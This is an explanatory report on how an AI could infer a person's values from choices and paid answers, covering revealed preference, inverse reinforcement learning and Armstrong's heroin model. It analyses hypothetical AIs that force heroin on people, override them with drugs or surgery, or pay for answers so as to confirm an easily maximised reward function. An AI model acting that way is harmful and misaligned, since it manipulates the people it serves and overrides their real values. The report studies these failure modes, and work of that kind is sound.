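# What a rational person's actions and answers reveal about their reward function when an AI can offer a short-term reward

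## The question and the concepts it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on a person's behalf needs to know something about what that person values, and it can infer this from what the person does and says. Computer scientists have studied this kind of inference since the late 1990s, mostly assuming that the system only observes the person. A system that can also offer people things partly causes the behaviour it learns from. The question in this report is what a rational person's response to the offer of a brief pleasure reveals about their values.

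Suppose an AI that arranges a person's evenings asks, "Do you value live classical music?" and offers a piece of chocolate for a "yes". The person says yes. They may love concerts and would have said yes without the chocolate. If concerts bore them and they like chocolate, the answer shows only that they would say yes to get chocolate. They may also have misheard the question or agreed out of politeness, in which case the answer shows neither a love of concerts nor a liking for chocolate. The AI hears the same answer in every case, so what it can conclude depends on how it thinks the person's values lead to their answers, and on what the person expects to happen next. For example, someone bored by concerts has a reason to say no if they know that a "yes" means a concert on each of the next hundred evenings.

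The case is a mild version of one that Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2016 in the comments on his post *Heroin model*. In his version, the short-term reward was heroin, and the question was whether the person's "true reward function" was one the AI had chosen.

### Reward functions, policies and discounting

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018), the function gives a number between −1 and 1 to every pairing of a situation with an action. Adding the same amount to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the person's choices, so an AI does not need to determine the amount added or the multiplier.

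A policy is what a person would do in each situation, including situations that never come up. Mindermann and Armstrong treat it as a function from situations to actions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use a more general version, in which the whole history so far determines the probability of each next action. If someone says "yes" when they can get chocolate and "no" when they can't, that is a fact about their policy, but it does not by itself show how much they value music. Observing someone's behaviour, for however long, can reveal at most their policy.

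Since an action can have consequences at many different times, a reward function needs a rule for adding them up. The usual rule is the discounted sum

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward that arrives after t periods and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller γ is, the less the future counts. Economists usually write the same thing with a discount rate r, dividing a reward t periods away by (1 + r)ᵗ, which makes γ equal to 1/(1 + r). The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937, although Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that his paper was mainly about how to measure utility.

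In the concert case, the discount factor alone can decide the reply. Suppose the chocolate is worth 1 now, and each of the hundred concerts, held daily from tomorrow, is worth −0.1 to someone who finds them boring. If γ is 0.99 per day, the concerts total about −6.3, and the person does better to say no. If γ is 0.9, they total about −0.9, and the person does better to say yes. The reward function is the same in both calculations, so an AI that assumed the wrong discount factor could mistake a bored but impatient person for a music lover.

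### Rational and noisily rational choice

Here, a rational person chooses the action that maximises the expected discounted sum of their own reward function, given what they believe. This definition doesn't set a standard for what people should value or require them to tell the truth. A rational person who cares more about chocolate than about honesty will falsely say "yes" to get chocolate unless lying leads to something worse. The definition also doesn't determine the discount factor γ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recounts that John Rawls and others thought it irrational to care less about a good merely because it comes later, while Derek Parfit's view of the self as a succession of overlapping selves makes it possible to defend discounting one's own future. People may also not discount by a constant factor, since many give immediate rewards extra weight, which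 is known as present bias.

Nobody chooses best every time, so modellers commonly replace the rational person with a noisily rational one, who makes errors at random and makes the costly ones less often. In this model, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b))

Here Q(a), the value of action a, is the discounted sum of rewards that a leads to. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action b, and β measures how reliably the person picks higher-value actions.

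In the concert question, if nothing follows from the answer and the person does not mind fibbing, "yes" is worth 1, for the chocolate, and "no" is worth 0. With β at 1, the probability of "yes" is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. With β at 3, it is about 0.95. At β = 0 both answers are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person becomes perfectly rational. Adding 10 to both values changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. Raising the value of the chocolate to 2 with β at 1 increases the probability of "yes" to about 0.88, and so does keeping the chocolate at 1 and raising β to 2. An AI that hears "yes" 88 times in a hundred therefore cannot tell, from that alone, whether the person values the chocolate more or makes fewer mistakes.

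Mindermann and Armstrong report that noisy rationality explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but they add that people depart from rationality in systematic ways and that repeated errors will distort the inference. Because the model cannot treat a habit as a mistake, the AI must conclude that a person values whatever they repeatedly choose. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models of how values lead to behaviour: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and causal entropy maximisation, which treats the person as seeking reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. All three amount to assuming that people are optimal apart from some noise, and the article concludes that in most real situations they will be misspecified, meaning that they leave out how the person actually chooses.

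### Inferring values from choices

Economists had a method for inferring values from choices well before computer scientists did. In 1938 Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the resulting method, called revealed preference, a person is taken to prefer what they chose to what they could have chosen instead. Someone who spends ten dollars on one basket of food, when another would have cost nine, reveals a preference for the one they bought. Choices must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference to yield a consistent ranking. Under this axiom, a person who chooses X when Y is available must not choose Y from another set that contains both. The *Preferences* entry gives a case in which a sensible person breaks it. A visitor stays for tea rather than going home, but on the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or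 cocaine, and the visitor leaves. The visitor learned something about the friend from the new offer, and this changed what staying for tea meant. Few economists followed Samuelson in doing away with mental states, and Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that the young Samuelson was never as committed a behaviourist as his reputation suggests. The method survives as a way to estimate preferences that people are assumed to have in their heads.

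Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the corresponding method in computer science. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They described a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another.

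Classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person knows their own reward function, at least well enough to act on it, and tries to maximize it as they would if they were alone. The AI only observes the person and doesn't offer them a short-term reward such as chocolate.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that doing a task as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot that is watching. For example, a person who makes coffee this way does not show the robot where the spare beans are. In their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot play a game in which the person's reward function determines the payoff of both. The person knows that function, while the robot starts only with probabilities over what it might be, and each sees the other's actions.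 Because they share the payoff, both gain when the robot learns from the person, so the person can benefit from doing something they would never do alone.

In one of the paper's examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. The person makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ = 0.52, so the person likes paperclips very slightly better. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that expects them to act this way learns only that θ is above one half. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, its best estimate is now 0.75, and it makes ninety paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to the person, whereas fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each. This gives up 0.04 of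 reward, but the robot then infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes fifty of each. An observer who applied revealed preference to that one act, without knowing that the person was teaching, would get θ slightly wrong.

In CIRL, the person can thus choose an act for its effect on what the AI believes. CIRL still assumes that the person knows their own reward function. It also assumes that this function is static, so nothing the AI does can change it, and that the person is rational or close to it. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objected that real people do not know their own values and are neither perfectly rational nor rational with one specific kind of noise.

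### Acts, answers and the two assumptions

An AI can use two broad kinds of data: acts, which bring about outcomes, as when someone buys a concert ticket, and answers, which are about outcomes. Leike and colleagues list many forms of human feedback used in machine learning, including demonstrations of a task, which are acts, and scores and comparisons between courses of action, which are closer to answers. Answers can reveal more preferences than acts can, because people have preferences between things they will never be in a position to choose between, such as which lottery prize to win, and one has to ask about those.

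The *Preferences* entry describes two ways to interpret a person's answer. One can treat it as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, but then false answers are hard to explain. Or one can treat it as one more piece of behaviour, which may serve other preferences, such as for privacy or status. This explains false answers, but it gives the person's words no special authority. The paid "yes" is about concerts if we treat it as a report. If we treat it as an act and assume the person is rational, it reveals that they prefer saying "yes" and having the chocolate to saying "no" and going without, a preference that people who love concerts and people who hate them may well share.

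The dispute over this case depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the person is rational. An AI that assumes this cannot attribute a puzzling reply to confusion or weakness of will. It has to look for values that would make the reply the best thing to say, and if no simple values explain it, the AI has to try stranger ones.

The other assumption is that the reward is short-term, meaning that the benefit ends soon, though the act or answer that earns it may have lasting consequences. A short-term reward can be weak, like the pleasure of a piece of chocolate, or intense, like the pleasure of a dose of heroin. In the discounted sum, such a reward enters only the first term or two, while any consequences of the answer can affect all the later terms.

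An AI can know that a reward is brief without knowing what it is worth to the person. Economists and philosophers ran into this problem with offers long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* describes a test for someone who will take either of two options. The observer adds a small incentive to one of them. If the person now takes only that one, they were indifferent before; if they will still take either, they could not compare the two. The entry calls the method "not uncontroversial" because the observer must assume how the person values the incentive. Assigning the chocolate a value of 1 required the same kind of assumption.

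People who accept both assumptions, at least for the sake of argument, have drawn very different conclusions from them. Armstrong claimed that an AI could reward a person for their answers and use those answers to conclude that the person has any reward function it chooses. The opposite view, supported by a theorem about identification in IRL, is that a rational person's responses to enough different offers determine their reward function, except for differences that would not change any choice. Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, AI alignment researchers who replied to Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), held that a learner cannot steer its own conclusions through its offers if it has a sound model, in which the person's answers result from values that exist before the learner acts.

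## The argument that a paid answer can support any conclusion

Armstrong's claim about paid answers builds on the post he was commenting on, *Heroin model*. In the post's model, an AI treats a person's reward function as an unchangeable fact, but it still forces heroin on someone who would rather avoid it.

### The heroin model

The AI in the model can only force heroin on the person or leave them alone. The person then strongly seeks out heroin, seeks it out, shows no interest either way, avoids it, or strongly avoids it. These responses do the person almost no good or harm, so they matter only as evidence about the reward function. Armstrong stipulates that the person desperately seeks more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and moderately avoids it if the AI leaves them alone.

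The AI starts with 25 candidate reward functions. Five of them are simple, meaning that the person's attitude to heroin is the same whatever the AI does: strong liking, mild liking, indifference, mild dislike or strong dislike. If the person strongly likes heroin, forcing it on them scores 2 and leaving them alone scores −2. If they mildly dislike it, forcing it on them scores −1 and leaving them alone scores 1.

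The other twenty are compound reward functions, which value the same thing differently depending on a condition, in this case whether the AI forced the drug on the person. Under one of them, the person strongly prefers heroin if the AI forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing the drug then scores 2, because the person gets something they strongly want, and leaving them alone scores 1, because they avoid something they mildly dislike.

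The AI also assumes that the person is rational, so their response always matches their reward function. Someone with a simple, mild dislike of heroin would moderately avoid it even after the AI drugged them.

At first the AI doesn't know how people react to the drug, but Armstrong gives it a rough idea that people think heroin is bad. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to a simple strong dislike and 0.45 to a simple mild dislike, which leaves 0.1 for the other 23 functions. Even if that last 0.1 is as favourable to forcing the drug as it could be, the expected scores are:

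forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

not forcing: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

The true expected score is therefore below −1.15 for forcing and above 1.15 for not forcing, so the AI does not force the person.

Now suppose that, before it acts, the AI learns exactly how people behave, including that this person would desperately seek heroin if drugged and moderately avoid it otherwise. No simple function fits, because a rational person with a simple function would respond the same way in both cases. Of the twenty compound functions, only the one described above fits. If the AI had spread the remaining 0.1 of its probability evenly over the 23 unlikely functions, it would have given this one about 0.4% at the start, and it is now certain of it. Forcing the drug on the person scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the AI forces the drug.

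### Why better prediction makes the AI behave worse

The AI's predictions are all correct, but its rule connecting reward functions to behaviour is wrong. Armstrong argues that heroin overrides whatever the person values, so anyone would seek more of it after the AI had forced it on them. An AI that accounted for this would learn nothing about the person's values from their drugged reaction.

Such an AI would know only the person's undrugged reaction. Five functions fit moderate avoidance: the simple mild dislike, and four compound functions that agree with it as long as the AI leaves the person alone. With the same even spread of the last 0.1, the simple mild dislike would have a probability of about 96%, so the AI's vague belief that heroin is bad would be enough to make it leave the person alone. The harm in Armstrong's version comes from the AI also knowing how the person would react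 to being drugged.

Armstrong argues that more observation cannot fix the rule either, because any behaviour is compatible with rationality if the reward function is complicated enough. As the AI gets better at predicting people, it finds more behaviour that only strange reward functions can explain.

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2020 in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, where the AI assumes that a person knows their own reward function and is noisily rational. He concluded that drugging the person would be among the best policies by the AI's own standard. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI with this flawed assumption might give someone heroin to find out whether they liked it, see them ask for more, and wrongly conclude that they did, but that it would not set out to mislead itself. Armstrong answered that this holds only if the AI can't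 already predict the drug's effect. If it can, it doesn't need the experiment, because it takes the predicted request for more heroin as confirmation that the person likes heroin. He expanded this answer into another post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, and later added a note there that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah's point.

### Compound reward functions

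Preventing the AI from considering compound functions, as a way to fix the heroin case, would also rule out many ordinary preferences. Someone without a bicycle has no use for a bicycle pump. If an AI gives them a bicycle, they will want a pump, and it would be right to conclude that they value pumps on the condition that they have a bicycle. As with heroin, the person wants something only after the AI has acted.

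Mindermann and Armstrong described the problem in terms of planners, the rules that turn a person's reward function into behaviour. In their setup, the AI can leave a person alone or override them, for example with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery, so that they act as if they were maximising a reward function the AI has chosen. The person is always rational under one planner, while under the other they are rational unless the AI overrides them, in which case they do what the AI makes them do, whatever they value. The person's reward function could be their ordinary one or a "twisted" one, which matches the ordinary one if the AI leaves them alone and the AI's chosen one if it overrides them.

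Only one of the four combinations makes a false prediction. If the person were always rational and had their ordinary reward function, they would carry on after the drug as they did before it. The remaining combinations fit the behaviour equally well:

- The person is always rational and has the twisted function, so the drugged behaviour is what they want.
- The AI has overridden the person, who still has their ordinary function.
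- The AI has overridden the person, who has the twisted function, and by coincidence the behaviour that the AI forced on them is just what they would have chosen.

Most people would say that the heroin user has ordinary values that the drug has overridden. An AI that assumes the user is rational has to rule out this explanation, which leaves it with the twisted function.

It is less clear that the AI would then force the drug. A commenter on *Heroin model* objected that nothing in the person's behaviour shows that forcing scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1. Suppose 1,000 is subtracted from every value that the fitting compound function assigns once the AI has forced the drug. The altered function predicts the same behaviour as the original, because the person never gets to choose whether the AI drugs them. But forcing the drug, which the AI should do under the original function, would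 now be a disaster. Which function the AI adopts depends on its starting assumptions.

The same commenter suggested that the AI could compare the two situations if the person could influence which one came about. Suppose what the person values depends on an event X, which the AI happens to cause whenever it gives them heroin. A rational person will try to bring X about if they are better off with it, and to prevent it if they are worse off. If they do neither, the AI should treat the two situations as about equally good, so it has no reason to give them heroin.

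Armstrong replied that he had taken how strongly the person sought heroin as a sign of how rewarding it was. The commenter asked why it wasn't a sign of how bad it had become to go without, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point. The objection succeeds against the last step of the model, because the scores of 2 and 1 come from Armstrong's scoring rule and not from anything the person does. Given its assumptions, the AI must still conclude that the person has a compound function.

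An AI that did consider both planners would presumably think a twisted function very improbable, but Mindermann and Armstrong show that this may not be enough to protect the person. Let ε be the probability of the twisted function. If the AI leaves a rational person alone, it can expect V, the most that their ordinary function allows. If it overrides them, it can expect

ε × V(new) + (1 − ε) × V(after)

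where V(new) is the score of the overridden person by the function the AI chose for them, and V(after) is the score of the same behaviour by their ordinary function. The AI can look for a function that is very easy to maximise and whose pursuit costs the person little by their ordinary function. If it finds one, overriding the person has the higher expected score. If the person was not fully rational to begin with, the AI gains even when ε is zero, since it can turn them into someone who pursues their own ordinary function without mistakes.

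The amount of harm that a small ε can justify depends on how large rewards can be. Mindermann and Armstrong cap them at 1 per step. Suppose a rational person can get at most 0.5 per step under their ordinary reward function, the new function gives the full 1, and ε is 1%. Overriding the person is then worthwhile only if it lowers their reward under the ordinary function by less than about 0.005 per step, which would rule out anything as harmful as heroin.

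Without a cap on rewards, the protection disappears. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* is named after arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. In the post, an AI can perform brain surgery that makes a person follow any policy. It operates if ε times the largest available reward exceeds the value of the person's ordinary reward function. If ε is one in a million, a twisted function with a reward of two million outweighs an ordinary function worth 1. One possible remedy is to put all the reward functions on a common scale, perhaps by dividing each by the most anyone could achieve under it, though the post leaves open whether doing this once, at the start, would always work.

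### Paying for "yes"

The drug alone lets the AI conclude only that the person wants more of it. The commenter pointed out that such a person could still be hard to satisfy, since a heroin user might demand twice as much as the AI could supply. A person who wanted the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second would give the AI an easier task, because it already is. Nothing in the model explained how the AI could use heroin to arrive at a wish like that.

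In Armstrong's answer, the AI asks a person who is on heroin whether their true reward function is r, and promises heroin for a "yes". Armstrong wrote that if the person is rational and the heroin is a short-term reward, the AI can conclude that their reward function is "any given r". So r could be a function that depends only on the speed of light.

An AI might prefer one answer to another for ordinary reasons. In the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong imagines a robot that has to find out whether someone wants a delivery at home or at the office. The trip to the office would use more energy. If the robot's instructions define the person's wish as whatever they say when it asks, the robot does better by getting them to say "home".

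The comment about the paid question is two sentences long and gives no derivation. The reconstruction below shows how the argument might run, with numbers chosen for illustration.

Let b be the dose's value to the person. Let L be the stake, what the person loses, by their own reward function, if the AI later acts on a wrong conclusion about them. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to later losses when they answer. Assume the person expects the AI to believe them.

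If r is their true reward function, "yes" earns the dose and "no" leads to the loss, so "yes" is better by b + wL. If r is false, "yes" earns the dose but leads to the loss, so the advantage of "yes" is b − wL, which can be negative. For a noisily rational person with two possible answers, this gives

P(yes, if r is true) = s(β(b + wL))

P(yes, if r is false) = s(β(b − wL))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better answer, and s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is 0.

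Judging by the formulas, Armstrong assumes that the person is rational and the reward is short-term so that a "yes" implies that r is true. A rational person takes the later loss into account, and a short-term reward is small compared with a lasting loss. Such a person would not accept a brief pleasure in exchange for an AI that spends years pursuing the wrong goals on their behalf.

The table shows three cases, all with β = 1 and L = 10. The likelihood ratio is the probability of "yes" if r is true divided by its probability if r is false. To update, the AI multiplies its earlier odds on r by this ratio. The last column assumes the AI initially gave r a probability of 1%.

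| Value of the dose (b) | Weight on later losses (w) | "Yes" if r is true | "Yes" if r is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of r after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.998% | 0.012% | about 8,100 | about 99% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 82% | 62% | about 1.3 | about 1.3% |
| 20 | 1 | almost 100% | 99.995% | about 1.00005 | about 1% |

Suppose the AI assumes that w is 1, but the person is craving heroin and their w is 0.05. They will say "yes" to a false r 62% of the time. When they do, the AI raises its probability for r from 1% to about 99%, although the answer justifies raising it only to about 1.3%. The calculation doesn't depend on what r is about, so the AI could get the same result for a claim about the speed of light or anything else.

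A somewhat larger dose makes a "yes" more likely but less convincing. If b is 3, the same person says "yes" to a false r about 92% of the time. The AI accounts for the stronger temptation to lie, so it ends up about 92% sure of r instead of 99%.

When b is 20, the dose is worth more than the stake even to someone who weighs later losses in full. Almost everyone therefore says "yes" to everything, and an AI that knows how much the dose is worth learns almost nothing from a "yes". A "no" would be overwhelming evidence against r, but even when r is false, the AI would get one only about once in 22,000 answers.

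The same reasoning applies to an example that Armstrong gave in reply to Christiano. He wrote that if someone is forced at gunpoint to report that they are maximally happy, a sensible model of people implies that they are lying, while a model on which "humans are rational" implies that they enjoy the threat. But the threat acts as a very large b, so a rational person will lie to avoid being shot unless honesty matters more to them than their life. An AI that assumed rationality and took the gun into account would expect the same report from happy and unhappy people. It would conclude that the person enjoys the threat only if it also assumed that people always tell the truth, or if it favored a strange reward function over the obvious motive of survival.

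### When the argument works

A perfectly rational person makes no random errors. If the dose is small enough that b is less than wL, they say "yes" only to their true reward function. If b is greater than wL, they say "yes" to every r, so an AI that knows b, w and L learns nothing from the answer. Neither case lets the AI choose what to conclude about the reward function.

The AI goes wrong when the dose is worth more than the weight the person gives the later loss, but less than the weight the AI thinks they give it. In the example, this happens for doses worth between 0.5 and 10. Heroin suits the example because craving might well lower w while the AI still assumes that the person looks ahead.

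Only the product of w and L appears in the formulas, so different mistakes by the AI can have the same effect. The person may have a present bias, which is the sort of irrationality Armstrong seems to have in mind. They may discount the future steeply but consistently. Or they may not believe that the AI will act on what they say, and so expect to lose very little. In the last two cases the person is rational as defined earlier, and the AI is wrong about their patience or their beliefs.

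The commenter who had objected to the scores in the heroin model predicted that a precise version of the paid question would also fail, because no behaviour can distinguish r from r − 1000. In this reconstruction, the 1,000 cancels out, and the AI becomes just as confident in r as before. But the objection is relevant to why the AI would choose one r over another. The AI can call a reward function easy to satisfy only by comparing its score with those of other functions. If adding or subtracting 1,000 doesn't change the person's behaviour, that comparison is meaningless until the AI settles on a common scale.

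The AI can also confirm only a limited number of functions. Suppose it asks the same person about two reward functions that can't both be true, one in which they want above all to live alone and one in which they want above all to live in a crowd. It offers a separate reward for each "yes" and gets both. If each function started with a probability of 1%, an AI that assumes w = 1 would be about 99% sure of the first function after the first answer, but would give each function just under 50% after the second. If it asked about a hundred such functions, each starting at 1% and one of them certain to be true, and heard "yes" every time, it would be back at 1% for each.

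Two contradictory answers should also make the AI doubt its assumption about w. The chance of hearing "yes" to both questions would be about 1 in 400,000 if w were 1, but about 39% if w were 0.05. After hearing both answers, an AI that had initially given w = 0.05 a probability of just 0.1% would be more than 99% sure of it, and its probability for each of the two functions would fall below 2%.

This kind of correction works because the AI knew in advance how the person might depart from its model. An AI that puts no limits on how people might go wrong can't rely on it, since Mindermann and Armstrong proved that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Armstrong expected that even an AI with several models of human error would steer its choice among them towards a reward function that was easy to maximise. Taylor and Christiano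 disputed this.

The AI can also explain two contradictory answers with a compound function, in which the person wants to live alone if the AI asks them about living alone, and in a crowd if it asks them about crowds. Both answers are then true. If the AI gave this function a probability of only one in 10,000 beforehand, and still assumes that w is 1, the probability rises to about 98%. Armstrong described the general method in his exchange with Taylor. The AI attributes to the person a liking that is "contingent on some minor fact", which can be anything that is true when the AI intervenes and false when it doesn't. With functions like these, the AI never has to count an answer as a lie or a mistake, and its choice of questions determines what the person values.

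## The argument that offers make a rational person's values measurable

Suppose an AI sees a person go to a free concert every Friday when they could have stayed at home. If the person is rational, a concert is worth at least as much to them as an evening at home. It might be worth slightly more or far more, and watching more Fridays won't show which, because each one repeats the same comparison. An AI deciding whether to spend forty dollars on a ticket for them needs to know how much more the concert is worth to them.

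*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this uncertainty into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers reward functions that differ only in units or in a constant added everywhere, and the function that gives every outcome the same value. Experimental unidentifiability covers functions that lead to the same choices in the situation the AI observed but would lead to different choices elsewhere. Observing the person in new situations can remove this second kind. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) gives the example of a maze with three goal squares. Someone who repeatedly walks through the same maze always goes to the nearest goal, so an observer never finds out about the other two. If the observer changes the maze, a different goal may become the nearest,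 and the person will go to that one instead.

### Choices that fit no reward function

New situations are useful only if some responses to them would count against a reward function. Armstrong argued that any behaviour is compatible with rationality if the reward function is complicated enough. This is not true if the function can depend only on what the person ends up with and more of a good is always better.

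Suppose a shopper buys only chocolate and tea. In the first week, chocolate costs $2 and tea costs $1, and they buy four chocolates and one tea for $9. In the second week the prices are swapped, and they buy one chocolate and four teas, again for $9. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $6. The first week's choice implies that the shopper values four chocolates and one tea more than one chocolate and four teas, since they could have bought the second basket and spent the remaining $3 on more of both goods. The second week's choice implies the opposite. No function that increases with the amount of each good fits both choices. A function that gives every basket the same value does fit them, but Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that it fits every possible set of purchases.

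The general test comes from *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964). Economists now state it using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A basket is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. Under GARP, if each basket in a chain is revealed preferred to the next, the person did not buy the last basket when the first cost less. Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of every good.

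Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*, set out the test as a list of inequalities. The observer looks for a number uᵢ for each basket and a positive number λᵢ for each shopping trip such that

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢaᵢⱼ

for every pair of baskets. Here aᵢⱼ is how much more basket j would have cost than basket i at the prices the person faced when they bought basket i. In the example, both differences are −3, so u₂ would have to be at most u₁ − 3λ₁, while u₁ would have to be at most u₂ − 3λ₂. Each basket would have to be worth less than the other.

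Purchases that pass the test may still reveal little. Suppose the shopper had bought mostly tea when tea was cheap and mostly chocolate when chocolate was cheap. Each time, the basket they bought would have cost $6 and the other $9. Both differences are now +3, and the inequalities have solutions, but neither basket is revealed preferred to the other. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into a utility function constructed this way, because when all the differences are positive, it can be made to rank the baskets in any order. An AI that could offer the shopper a free choice between the two baskets would find out which they preferred.

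### Searching for the price at which an act changes

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how much an AI can learn if it can design the choices and add rewards to them. In the paper's model, a person has an intrinsic reward function θ, which stays the same from task to task. Each task adds a reward R, which the AI knows, and the person does whatever maximises θ + R. In one example, θ represents the principles of good driving, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and R rewards the driver for completing a parallel park.

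The proof of their Theorem 1 uses a very simple environment. In every situation except one, the person can either stay permanently or move permanently to a reference situation. The reference situation has a value of zero, which only sets the starting point of the scale. If the person stays in situation s, they receive θ(s) + R(s) at every step, and if they leave, they receive nothing. A rational person therefore stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive, leaves if it is negative, and may do either if it is zero.

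Suppose the reference situation is spending every evening at home and the alternative is spending every evening at a concert. The AI knows only that a concert is worth between −1 and 1 more than an evening at home. The true figure is −0.37. The AI makes a series of offers of extra reward for each evening at a concert, choosing each offer to halve the remaining range.

| Offer | Size per evening | Response | What θ must be |
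|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | goes home | between −1 and 0 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | stays | between −0.5 and 0 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | goes home | between −0.5 and −0.25 |
| 4th | 0.375 | stays | between −0.375 and −0.25 |
| 10th | 0.3691 | goes home | between −0.3711 and −0.3691 |

The range starts with a width of 2 and halves with each offer, so after ten offers its width is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Ten more offers would make it about a thousand times narrower. If the concert had been worth more to the person than an evening at home, the AI would have used negative offers, which lower the reward for going to the concert, until the person chose the evening at home.

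In the theorem, the number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of situations, because the AI sees what the person would do from every starting point and searches for all the values at once. An AI that could observe only one choice at a time would have to make offers for each situation separately, so a hundred situations with ten offers each would require a thousand offers.

This result requires the AI to choose the tasks. If someone else sets them, the AI might see the same task every day, and it could copy what the person did without learning anything new about θ. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm for arbitrary tasks that limits the number of serious mistakes to the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the largest loss the person will tolerate. This limit doesn't guarantee that the AI will identify the person's values.

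### What remains undetermined

Proposition 1 of the same paper shows that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task if and only if they differ by the same constant in every situation. Adding a constant changes no choice. For the other direction, suppose two functions, θ and θ′, differ by more than a constant. The AI sets the task reward to −θ′, which cancels θ′. Someone whose true function is θ′ is now indifferent between all situations, but someone whose true function is θ still prefers some situation j to some situation i. The AI then lets the person choose between staying in i and moving to j, and adds a bonus for staying that is too small to outweigh this preference, so the person stays if their function is θ′ and moves if it is θ.

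Offers therefore also let the AI determine the scale of a person's values. In Amin and Singh's earlier version, the AI can change which actions lead where but doesn't add rewards of known size. It needs only a logarithmic number of experiments, but it can't distinguish a reward function from one with every value doubled. Suppose one person values a concert at 0.3 more than an evening at home and another values it at 0.6 more. Without an offer, both go. If the AI offers each of them a reward of 0.45 for staying home, only the second person goes.

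The same method separates values from errors. In the earlier example, a person who said "yes" 88% of the time to get chocolate could have valued it at 2 with β at 1, or at 1 with β at 2. Suppose the AI also offers something worth 1 for saying "no". In the first case, "yes" is still better by 1, and the person says it about 73% of the time. In the second case, the two answers are equally good, and the person says "yes" half the time.

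An AI that can vary only its offers, not the environment, may be unable to learn some values. Amin and colleagues show that it can identify the whole reward function only if the person's options lead them to spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each situation. The commenter's objection to Armstrong's heroin model is an example of this problem, because the person has no influence over whether the AI drugs them. To find out whether the person is better off with the drug, the AI would have to let them choose, and find out how large a reward it would have to offer for them to accept the drug. Someone who wants to avoid heroin would accept it only for a large reward.

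### Policy teaching and environment design

The idea of learning someone's rewards from how they respond to incentives is older than repeated IRL. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) study an interested party that can offer rewards but can't force anyone to act. In their example, parents want a child to come straight home from school, but the child goes to the park and stays there. The parents don't know how much the child likes the park, and they can offer only limited incentives.

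Their method begins with the reward functions that would explain the child's current route. It picks one as a guess and works out an incentive that would lead a child with those rewards to take a route the parents like better. If the real child takes a different route, the guess was wrong, and the new route also rules out other candidates. If the child takes the predicted route, the parents keep the incentive as the best so far and look for a candidate under which they could do better. The search ends when no such candidate is left. In simulations on small grids, the most effective way of picking guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average.

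This gives the parents a good incentive without necessarily measuring all the child's values, because they don't need to know exactly how much the child likes the park if every remaining possibility leads to the same offer. In *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) consider an interested party that wants a particular pattern of behaviour, and give conditions for logarithmic convergence towards it.

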